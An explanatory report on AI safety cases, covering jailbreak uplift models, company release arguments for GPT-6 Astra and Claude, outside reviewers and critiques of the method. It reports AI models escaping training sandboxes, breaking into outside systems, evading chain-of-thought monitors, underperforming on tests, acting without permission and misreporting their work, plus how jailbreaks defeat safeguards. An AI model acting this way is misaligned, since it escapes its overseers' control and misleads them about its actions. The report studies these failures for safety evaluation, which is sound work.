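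A developer can respond to such doubts by making every estimate more pessimistic, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations may "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason. They describe their own version as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more useful than no model. They cite expert judgement as the evidence for their choice of requests, assumptions and parameters. The calculation makes those judgements explicit, so a reviewer can change one and see whether the conclusion still holds, but it does not make the judgements better informed.

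### Correcting a failure within a month

Safeguards that pass tests before release may fail afterwards, because many more people will be trying to get past them and someone who only wants to show off may post a jailbreak that an attacker can copy. Clymer and colleagues give their developer three policies. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit. It keeps the red team working after release, for months at a time, and lets members look for jailbreaks online and buy them, as an attacker might. If the forecast shows risk rising above the limit, the developer corrects the problem within a month by improving the safeguards or, if that fails, restricting access.

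They admit that the month is arbitrary and stands for however long a particular developer would need, and they advise developers to rehearse their response before release. They use a simulation to investigate how fast attackers can exploit a failure, which determines whether a month is short enough.

In the simulation, attackers start at random times. On a chosen day somebody releases a universal jailbreak, and the safeguards stop working altogether. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone with an unprotected assistant. Risk then climbs slowly, because a successful attempt still takes a long time. With the parameters Clymer and colleagues chose, risk takes three months to cross the limit. A developer that responds within one month therefore has time to spare, even if the only remedy is to withdraw the assistant.

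The developer in the invented example above would have much less time to respond. If its safeguards failed completely, and we again draw straight lines between the known points, attackers who finished a month after the failure would have had an unprotected assistant for that month, on top of whatever they had achieved before. Deaths would by then be running at about 42 a year, an uplift of 29, and the uplift would have passed 10 in less than two weeks. The time is short partly because the developer had little margin to begin with and partly because so many of the attackers work quickly. A developer in that position would have to promise a response within days, so the three-month figure should not be treated as a general finding about AI assistants.

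The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not attract new attackers, though a widely reported one might. The developer can only respond to a failure it has noticed. If a jailbreak circulated privately for more than two months before the red team found it, the developer would have less than one of the three months left to respond.

### When a few requests are enough

Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is difficult to make where an attacker could do great damage with only a few requests. Several of the safeguards become more effective as an attacker makes more requests. Bans follow repeated suspicious behaviour, and daily retraining helps against an attacker who needs to reuse a jailbreak later. Someone who needs one good answer might get it before either takes effect. In the paper's model, E(r) is small when r is small, so the safeguards add little delay.

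A promise to respond within a month doesn't help if the harm can follow within days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open question. The question is pressing in cybersecurity, where OpenAI has already rated models as Critical. Experts who tested Astra on a browser needed 29 hours to get past the browser's sandbox, only slightly longer than the 24 hours between daily updates to the safeguards. They had the browser's source code, so the test does not show what a novice could do, but it does suggest that an assumption of two weeks' effort would need strong evidence.

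Cyberattacks raise another difficulty because they take so many forms that it is hard to write a set of requests that represents them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest having the red team seek help with tasks that are unusually easy or that closely resemble innocent work. If the team cannot get help even with those, it probably cannot get help with the rest. The developer would still have to support that inference with experiments or expert judgement.

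If safeguards on the assistant can't delay misuse long enough, the developer might try to reduce the damage in other ways. Companies could use AI to find and repair flaws in power grids or hospitals before attackers exploit them. In the uplift model, this lowers D or the chance of success, but doesn't change how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. If better defences halved the damage from each success in the worked example, the uplift would fall from 6 to 3. The developer would then rely on other people to install the repairs.

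### Guidance from the UK government and Google DeepMind

The example is one way of carrying out a more general procedure. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from early 2025, recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom, and under which assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that restrict what the system will do, those that restrict who can use it, and those that keep the others effective over time.
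3. Gather and document evidence that the safeguards are sufficient.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements.

The first step is to shift responsibility from the user to the developer. Many companies' usage policies forbid users to carry out cyberattacks with the model. The AI Security Institute recommends turning such a rule into a requirement that the safeguards prevent these attacks. The developer then needs evidence that the safeguards meet the requirement, so publishing a policy is no longer enough.

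The steps do not specify how much evidence is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that a developer needs a way to measure how well its safeguards work and a threshold for restricting a release. The uplift model is meant to supply both. In other respects, the general principles are more demanding than the example by Clymer and colleagues. They recommend that outsiders either gather or assess the evidence, and they describe publishing the final justification as valuable, with sensitive details removed if necessary. The developer in the example could follow every policy without showing its case to anyone.

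Google DeepMind's approach has two closely related forms of misuse case, which Shah and colleagues call "inability" and "red teamed". In both, the developer tries to misuse its own model, using harmless substitutes for the real harm. Failure is evidence that the model lacks the ability if no protections are in place, or that the protections work if they are switched on. Shah and colleagues call this reasoning naive on its own, because attackers may try harder than the developer did. They also want the red team to be separate from the people who built the protections, so that the two groups do not share blind spots.

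They also acknowledge a gap in the second form. Red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but relating that difficulty to the overall risk requires more research. The uplift model is meant to close this gap, but it relies on estimates that nobody can yet check. A developer that leaves the gap open avoids those estimates but cannot say whether a safeguard that took its red team 500 hours to defeat is strong enough.

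*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026 by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that there is no accepted way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they should strengthen as models improve. Evaluations still concentrate on the model and largely neglect access controls and monitoring after release, both of which the example case includes. GovAI also recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way a company offers a model, because they may differ. For example, if a red team spends months failing to get past the safeguards on a company's public chat service, that is little evidence about the same model on a platform with fewer checks.

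## What have companies published, and who checked it?

Developers release models before researchers have agreed on how to measure safeguards, and they publish documents to justify the releases. Few follow the layout of a safety case, but readers can still check them for the four parts that Buhl and colleagues describe: an objective, arguments, evidence and a scope.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

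In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections that its safety framework calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had not established that the model crossed its capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model, but could no longer do so. Two months later, OpenAI gave much the same reason for its rating of ChatGPT agent.

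Anthropic designed the protections only to stop people with basic technical training from getting extended help with such a weapon, from the first step to the last. A universal jailbreak might refute the claim that the protections do this, but one harmful answer would not. A separate set of more than 100 security controls protects the model's weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which makes it harder to copy out a file as large as a model.

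The main safeguard is a pair of classifiers like those in the example by Clymer and colleagues. When Anthropic tested a prototype before the release, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and did not find one. The classifiers cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a later version. Within about a week, four participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

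Anthropic published both the success and the failure of its classifiers in testing. It also reported the 3,000 hours spent on testing, which gives the measure of effort that a safeguard argument needs. Outsiders can therefore follow much of the reasoning. But the tests covered earlier versions of the classifiers, and they provide no way to convert 3,000 hours into a level of risk.

In a 2025 update to its framework, Google DeepMind promised "safety case reviews prior to external launches" for models that reach a relevant critical capability level, its name for a capability threshold. Each review is supposed to show that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Winsome Marketing, an agency that quotes the passage on its blog, complains that manageable risk is not the same as no risk. Every safety case accepts some risk, so the complaint is a little unfair, but "manageable" doesn't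 specify how much risk is acceptable.

According to Business Standard, the documentation for Google's Gemini models reports tests of content safety separately from tests of advanced capabilities. These results are evidence, but to judge a release, an outsider would need to see Google DeepMind's review, in which the company has to argue from the results to a conclusion about risk.

### The argument for releasing GPT-6 Astra

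OpenAI had a harder case to make for Astra because it had already conceded that the model met its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards for a model at this level during development as well as before release, even if the company never plans to release it. Two days before the launch in September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It published a safety overview and a system card on launch day.

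| Part of a safety case | What OpenAI offered for Astra | What a reviewer would still want |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | An amount of remaining risk that counts as sufficient |
| Arguments | Layers of protection against two dangers: malicious users, and the model acting without authorization | A reason why the layers together are enough |
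| Evidence | Refusal rates, attempts to break the safeguards, simulated temptations, outside tests | The effort an attacker needs, and results that outsiders can reproduce |
| Scope | General release, with advanced cyber functions limited to a small group of testers at first | The changes in use that would require a new argument |

The first danger is misuse. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests, uses classifiers to check what gets past the training, and has staff look for abuse afterwards. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For accounts OpenAI considers risky, Astra refuses a wider range of requests, and monitoring covers more of the user's history.

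The share of requests that get through fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement, but it is hard to say how much it improves safety. If an attacker can keep trying, and each attempt independently has an 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, the attacker has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers and account bans would stop some of them. The example only shows why Clymer and colleagues measure time and effort. To use a refusal rate in their uplift model, one must also know how quickly an attacker can try again and what happens when they do.

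Anthropic made a related criticism of the whole industry in a research paper of 13 November. According to Business Standard's summary, single prompts and refusal rates may reveal little about how a model behaves in a real conversation, where a user can change the context gradually. Anthropic prefers to simulate the conversation and fail the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. OpenAI did run tests over several turns. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as more robust than Sol over longer interactions but gives no figure.

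The argument probably depends more on the limit on access than on the refusal rate. OpenAI first opened advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. It expected the public version to obstruct more legitimate work than it would ultimately like. Some of the most alarming results in OpenAI's announcement come from the configuration with Daybreak Blue access, so they are good evidence of what the model can do but don't describe what an ordinary customer gets.

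### Would the model act without permission?

The second danger is that a model causes harm without a malicious user directing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were misaligned, meaning they acted in ways their developer did not want. Astra, a more capable model, was not involved, but OpenAI now had to argue that Astra would not do the same when customers used it.

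It built a test from the incident. The testers placed tempting targets, or honeypots, in the security infrastructure around the hardest ExploitGym tasks, so that a model could try to break into them instead of solving its task. With production safeguards off, Sol tried to break into the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never bypassed an automatic reviewer that had denied it permission for an action, even though a badly configured system made this possible.

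The UK's AI Security Institute got a very different result. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in the institute's simulations, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out an unauthorized supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). The institute stressed that the tests did not attack real systems.

The same two models ranked in opposite orders on OpenAI's honeypots and the institute's simulations. Both results could be right. The institute's test may have offered a temptation that OpenAI had not trained against. Astra may also have recognised OpenAI's honeypots as a test, which would make its perfect score less informative. Either way, "Astra made no such attempts" is good evidence about one kind of situation, but a safety case needs a claim about all the situations that customers will create.

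OpenAI also had broader evidence from replaying more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks in a simulation, where Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. These tasks are closer to ordinary use than a honeypot is. However, OpenAI's overview gives the ratio without the counts, and half of a large number could still be too many. The objective was to make the risk small enough, but this comparison shows only that Astra is better than the model before it, and much of the published case supports that same claim.

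In addition to alignment training, OpenAI put monitors on every external use of Astra that involves tools. The monitors check the model's actions and its chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before it answers), and can stop a task they classify as unauthorized. In ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, the user may be able to review the action. For businesses that connect to the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops without this option.

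OpenAI published some evidence that is unfavorable to itself. Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI says these results mostly come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

The reply has some merit, but alignment training and monitoring are less independent than they look. The monitors matter most if the training has failed, and that is also when a model is most likely to try to evade them. OpenAI's tests in which the model was not told to evade the monitors cannot establish how well they would work if the training failed. OpenAI did disclose the problem, so outsiders can see it.

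The scope of the case also changed after launch. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, according to the card's change log (OpenAI, 2026). A model that runs continuously has more opportunities to do something unwanted than one that answers a question and stops. OpenAI had encountered this problem in July. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that the existing tests had missed, and that OpenAI suspended access while it built better tests. A safety case for Astra would therefore need a separate argument for dots, even though they use the same model.

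### OpenAI adopts the term

On the day it added that appendix, OpenAI also published guidelines for training frontier models, in which it called safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards". It thought AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well. They do not cover internal or external deployment.

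The previous two sections covered deployment cases, in which the developer argues that customers can't misuse the model badly enough to matter. The first documents that OpenAI called safety cases are about training. In a training case, the developer argues that an unfinished model, which may behave badly, won't escape or do damage while it learns.

The guidelines give fairly concrete steps to support this. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for reward hacking, or getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. They should have both software agents and people check training data. They should also track whether the model recognises tests, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. Automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, since a model rewarded for its reasoning could learn to hide what the monitors look for.

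Other OpenAI guidelines concern containment. The company recommends using intermediate versions of its models to attack the sandboxes, or closed environments, in which those models will train. It also recommends that developers store the agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them later, and use a live monitoring system that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the run.

Under the guidelines, staff should also put dissent in writing through pre-mortems, in which they imagine that a run has gone wrong and explain why. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, reports that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist have to approve. He would add the board and the technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. He also worries about listing risks and dealing with each one, and doubts that following every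 guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but he considers the full list far better than current practice.

Seven weeks later, this goal had partly become a procedure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reported that the company had "introduced new processes such as safety cases" and that these slowed its releases. OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model advances to the next.

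| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in closed environments | Sandboxing and monitoring, because alignment is still uncertain |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | More on alignment and controls around the model |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside | More on alignment and controls around the model |

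The order is logical because a model in a sealed environment can be badly aligned without doing much harm. The developer can therefore start with strong containment and weak evidence of alignment, but needs better evidence as containment loosens. Employees may give a model access to the internet and the company's messages and code before its public release, so a review at release would come too late to address some of the danger.

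An incident on 20 September shows what the research stage has to guard against. An OpenAI model in training found a flaw in the network controls and reached a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company has since cut off live internet access during frontier training, and now has teams of its strongest models try to escape.

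OpenAI has also built what it calls a Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. That figure is useful because a reviewer can test it, but it excludes the time before somebody gives the command. In September, most of the delay came between the alarm and the stop. The automatic pause in the guidelines addresses that delay more directly. A safety case for a training run would need evidence for the whole sequence, from the model's first unauthorized action to the moment it stops.

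### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

A process for justifying releases should sometimes end in a refusal, and in September 2026 one did. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, who heads OpenAI's safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. It had not crossed a new threshold of dangerous ability. But it was less prone to what Jain called laziness, the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Mint describes a choice between a more persistent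 model and one that stays within its authority.

This trade-off is awkward for a company that sells agents, because customers want persistence. It also means that training intended to make a model more useful can make it less safe, without making it much better at any of the listed dangerous capabilities. A safety case that consisted only of capability tests would have missed the problem. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the decision as a normal part of business. By Altman's account, OpenAI didn't ship the model because it would not have been good for users.

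The coverage gives no score that the model had to reach and no figure for how far it fell short, so the standard it was held to is less clear. The next release makes that standard harder to work out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier model. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, which says the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. They were also easier to jailbreak at first, and OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse.

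OpenAI rejected one model partly because it misled users about its work, then seven weeks later released another that had become worse at admitting what had gone wrong. The second fault may be much milder, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discloses it in a separate section on "blocker deception". But an outsider would need both sets of results, and the standard OpenAI applied to them, to see why only one model passed. The rejection is good evidence that internal testing can stop a release, but weaker evidence that the same standard would stop the next one.

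### Who reviews the arguments

Most of the testing still happens inside the companies. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from different departments, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In the November post, OpenAI writes that the advisory group "may" review the company's determinations, so some are presumably made without its review.

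| Reviewer | What it examines | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Test results and proposed safeguards | Recommends; leadership decides |
| Safety and Security Committee | Leadership's decisions | Can delay a launch, by OpenAI's account in 2024 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models before release | None |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | None announced |
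| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions | None announced |
| Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests after training | None announced |
| Goodfire | Models during training runs | None announced |

Internal reviewers know the most and are the least independent. They can see the failed tests and question the engineers, but their employer wants to ship the product. None of the outside reviewers in the table has the offshore regulator's power to stop the activity.

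Government institutes are more independent but see less. In August, before settling Astra's rating, OpenAI promised to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model's cyber capabilities before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The system card OpenAI published with Astra includes alignment evaluations by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and the institute's evaluation of how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. The institute's supply-chain simulation found behaviour that OpenAI's honeypots did not, which shows the value of outside testing. But the institute is not a regulator, so it can warn a developer and publish its findings, but the developer decides whether to release the model.

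Outside reviewers do not always agree. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's own tests found little change in biology since GPT-6 Astra. According to Mowshowitz, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. In cybersecurity, the AI Security Institute placed it at the frontier, while Irregular found no improvement over its predecessor.

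Mowshowitz suspects that the model noticed the biology tests and held back. That would fit its greater awareness of being tested, but the tests may also have measured different skills. The disagreement became visible because OpenAI published findings from several reviewers, where a developer that chose one reviewer would have had a single answer.

A third arrangement gives outsiders longer access inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI signed in autumn 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the work, the four can use intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps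 in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, but it will publish its findings.

This goes well beyond early access to a finished model. An evaluator with the training data can check whether the model was trained on the test questions, and one with the monitoring records can count the alarms that nobody acted on. OpenAI linked the agreements to commitments it had made under a voluntary accord with the White House. It chose the reviewers itself, whereas some lawmakers propose using state-designated bodies. The reviewers had not yet reported when OpenAI announced the agreements.

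In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. It concluded that the risk of such sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report with access to material that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It agreed with the conclusion but objected to parts of the argument and evidence. This is more useful to outside readers than simple approval, because it shows that METR followed the reasoning, found weak steps and still thought the conclusion held. The review could not have stopped Anthropic from offering the models, which were already in use.

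The timing of review may matter more as companies keep models internal. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control, and that some might never reach the public. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risk. A reviewer who waits for release would never see a model that stays internal, whereas METR's assessment at OpenAI begins while the model is still in training.

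## Where are these arguments weak, and how have they failed?

Some safety engineers think the AI version of the safety case has lost what made the original useful. Feakins and colleagues reviewed 13 papers and company policies on AI safety cases and found that most of them try to justify a finished model at release. In established practice, engineers start the case when they start the design and keep revising it until they retire the system.

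### Starting the argument too late

An AI developer tends to argue that a model is safe because the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Feakins and colleagues compare this with how engineers justify an aircraft. Nobody would accept an airliner merely because it had not crashed in tests. Engineers do test aircraft, for example against bird strikes, but the argument for flying in one rests mainly on choices its designers made over years to keep it from failing.

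A fuller safety case for a model that might help with biological weapons would begin with the training data. The developer could remove dangerous material, though there is too much text to catch all of it. It would then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further guardrails and watch for misuse after release. At each stage it would record the remaining risk, and the person responsible for that risk would either accept it or spend more on reducing it.

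Evidence from these early stages becomes more valuable as test results become harder to trust, because a model cannot change what its developer removed from the data before training. GPT-6 Astra could underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to.

The criticism is less fair to what AI researchers say about the period after release. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper keeps its red team working for months after launch, and the one in Goemans and colleagues' paper promises to watch for new kinds of attack. Most of these cases do leave out the design stage, because AI developers have no theory that lets them predict how a training choice will affect a model's behaviour, the way aircraft engineers can calculate how a wing will behave under load. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the quantitative methods from their own field will be hard to apply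 to systems this uncertain.

They also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage of a model's life, because decisions at one stage affect the others. The same objection would presumably apply to OpenAI's later rules on training, which treat training separately from deployment.

### Evidence without an argument

Another complaint is that Goemans and colleagues' template rests the claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The evidence is the developer's plan to watch for new attacks and withdraw the model, and the template needs to explain why that plan should be expected to work in time.

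Feakins and colleagues warn that such gaps can lead to "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving what the company already planned to do. They take the idea from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the people who prepared it largely assumed that an aircraft with more than thirty years of service must be safe, and they documented that assumption instead of testing it.

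Feakins and colleagues do not think AI researchers want to produce documents of this kind, and they call the testing methods rigorous. But a developer that starts its safety case after setting a launch date has little time to act on anything it learns from the case.

### Does arguing for safety distort the search for danger?

Ryan Greenblatt raises a more basic objection in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He argues that a researcher who sets out to show a model is safe will think less clearly about whether it is. He expects the effect to be worse inside a company that would release the model anyway, because the company would want the document to make it look as good as possible.

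Greenblatt proposes that companies publish risk reports instead. Each report would gather the significant evidence for and against danger, including security incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees about their concerns. Outside experts with no financial stake would check the report and anything the company wants to remove before publication. The report would not have to conclude that the risk is any particular size.

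He considers the obvious objection that this is too lenient on developers. Evidence about new models is often thin, and a company can avoid looking for more. Thin evidence is a reason to stop if the developer must show that its model is safe, but a reason to carry on if outsiders must show that it is dangerous.

Greenblatt agrees that the burden should fall on the developer, but he doubts that asking for safety cases would put it there. He expects companies to write bad ones, and he does not think pointing out the flaws would persuade anyone to take strong action. He would still let a developer include a safety case in a risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

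The disagreement is therefore mostly about what companies would do if they couldn't make a good safety case. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that a developer will give up a release. However, OpenAI had a replacement ready within two months, so the decision is little evidence of what the company would do with a model its future depended on.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, accept that people who write safety cases tend to reason toward the answer they want. They propose that the developer's team argue for safety as well as it can, while reviewers inside and outside the company are given the opposite motive, to find flaws in the argument. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of launching a missile by accident. Someone involved said the reviewers found it partly because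 they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

One weakness of the comparison with a trial is that an AI developer usually decides for itself whether its critics have won, whereas in court a judge or jury decides between the lawyers.

Even so, an explicit argument is easier to critique than a set of test results. If a developer writes that novices can use at most three answers a day, a biologist can dispute the number and anyone can see which conclusions depend on it. The developer can then revise that part of the case.

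Writing a safety case can also change what a team pays attention to. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes how his team had prepared detailed cases for hypothetical future models before attempting one for models in use. The team then had to establish what security and evidence the company really had, which changed the team's focus "quite dramatically" and, he thought, usefully. His account is first-hand, but it doesn't show whether the team also became too sympathetic to its own conclusion.

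Risk reports can also leave out dangers. A forum commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic's first risk report omits some despite running to 104 pages. It proposes a "Risks Not Considered" section in which the company would explain each omission, in some cases in a sentence or two. A safety case would benefit from the same section.

Researchers disagree about how much effort safety cases deserve. Joshua Clymer, who led two of the main papers on them, expects most of their value to come from making researchers think more clearly. But he thinks publishing a comprehensive case is more work than it is worth, and prefers risk reports for now. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks safety researchers spend far too much time on plans that only a company willing to make serious sacrifices would adopt. Others would make safety cases a priority because they think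 a developer who wants to release a possibly dangerous model should have to explain why it is safe enough.

### How sure can a reader be?

A safety case usually ends in an unqualified statement, such as "deploying the model does not pose unacceptable risk". Barrett and colleagues tried to determine how much confidence such a statement deserves by applying Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues.

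Under Assurance 2.0, the people writing a safety case first build the argument for safety and check that each step follows from the one below. Then they look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument. Finally, they list the doubts they could not remove and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A defeater can attack an argument's claim, its evidence, or the link between them. For example, the claim that the pipe on the oil platform will hold at 100 bar rests on a pressure test at 150 bar. Evidence that the pipe has already leaked at 80 bar would contradict the claim. A faulty pressure gauge would make the test result unreliable. If the pipe has corroded since the test, the result may be accurate but no longer supports the claim.

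Barrett and colleagues applied the method to the part of the template that Feakins and colleagues criticise for having no argument, and they supplied one. In their argument, the developer will need at most seven days to notice a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take the model offline. They then assigned some invented probabilities.

| Claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the assumption behind it |
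|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 60% | 80% |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day of learning that the case has failed | 80% | 70% |
| Together, these steps take no more than seven days | | 80% (no delays between steps) |

The argument holds only if all seven of these things are true. If they are independent, the chance that all are true is the product of the seven numbers, or about 17%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. Here the doubts total 150%, so this method gives no confidence in the argument.

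These were made-up figures for an argument with known holes, but better figures do not help as much as one might hope. Suppose a safety case depends on ten independent premises, and the developer is 95% sure of each:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If a safety case depends on ten independent premises and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the developer would have to be about 99.5% sure of every premise. For their seven-part fragment of a safety case, Barrett and colleagues calculate that each part would need 99.3% confidence. They think this would be very hard to reach for claims about future events, such as whether executives will withdraw a profitable model.

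This calculation depends heavily on whether the premises are independent. If the ten premises were either all true or all false, the chance that they were all true would be 95%. If no two could be false at the same time, it would be 50%, the same figure we get by adding up the doubts. (Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that the two sides of this sum are equal when the doubts are independent. They are equal only when the doubts cannot overlap.) Real premises fall somewhere in between. The same overworked team might be responsible for monitoring attacks, updating the case and shutting down the model, so one cause could make all three claims false.

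A confidence of 60% means that the argument has a 40% chance of containing a false premise, not that the model has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, since the model may be harmless even if the argument is wrong. But the doubt matters when the risk limit is very strict. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows a yearly risk of one in ten million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument for meeting this limit is wrong, and that if it is wrong, the yearly risk is one in a thousand. That possibility alone contributes a yearly risk of one in 100,000, a hundred times the limit.

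A developer can strengthen a safety case by supporting the same claim with separate arguments. If two arguments each had a 60% chance of being sound and failed independently, the chance that at least one was sound would be 84%. The developer would have to show that the arguments were independent, which is doubtful for a pair such as Astra's alignment training and the monitors that watch Astra.

Barrett and colleagues' method also penalises thoroughness, because every new claim with any doubt attached lowers the total, even if the author added it to fill a gap. The method needs numbers that nobody has, so the researchers tried getting them from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, each playing an expert such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies estimated a 67% chance that developers have incentives not to shut a model down, and a 19% chance that models scheme to get round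 the testers' training. The estimates were consistent across runs, but 50 copies of one model can easily share the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to remain involved for now.

Practitioners are sceptical too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on such arguments, of whom one had a positive view of putting numbers on confidence and 13 had a negative one. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend using the numbers for comparisons. In the example above, removing the main doubt about monitoring would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while removing the main doubt about shutting down would raise it only to 20%. A team could reasonably start with monitoring, even if it did not believe any of the totals.

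### Espionage with a released model

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude in a cyber-espionage campaign it had detected that September. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. By Anthropic's account, the group targeted about thirty organisations around the world and got into a few of them. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a few decisions. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the organisations as it investigated.

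These findings are Anthropic's own, but they describe the kind of event that a deployment case ought to address. Claude was available to customers at the time, with its ordinary safeguards running. Yet the campaign did not refute Anthropic's argument for its ASL-3 protections, because that argument covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not Claude's safety in general.

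The example cases by Goemans and colleagues and by Clymer and colleagues would not have covered the campaign either, because both concern attackers without expertise. A state-backed group already has skilled people and money. If Anthropic's account is right, Claude mainly gave the group labour, which let it attack more organisations with the same staff. A test of skill would miss this, so a developer would also have to measure how much work the model saves an expert and decide how much is acceptable.

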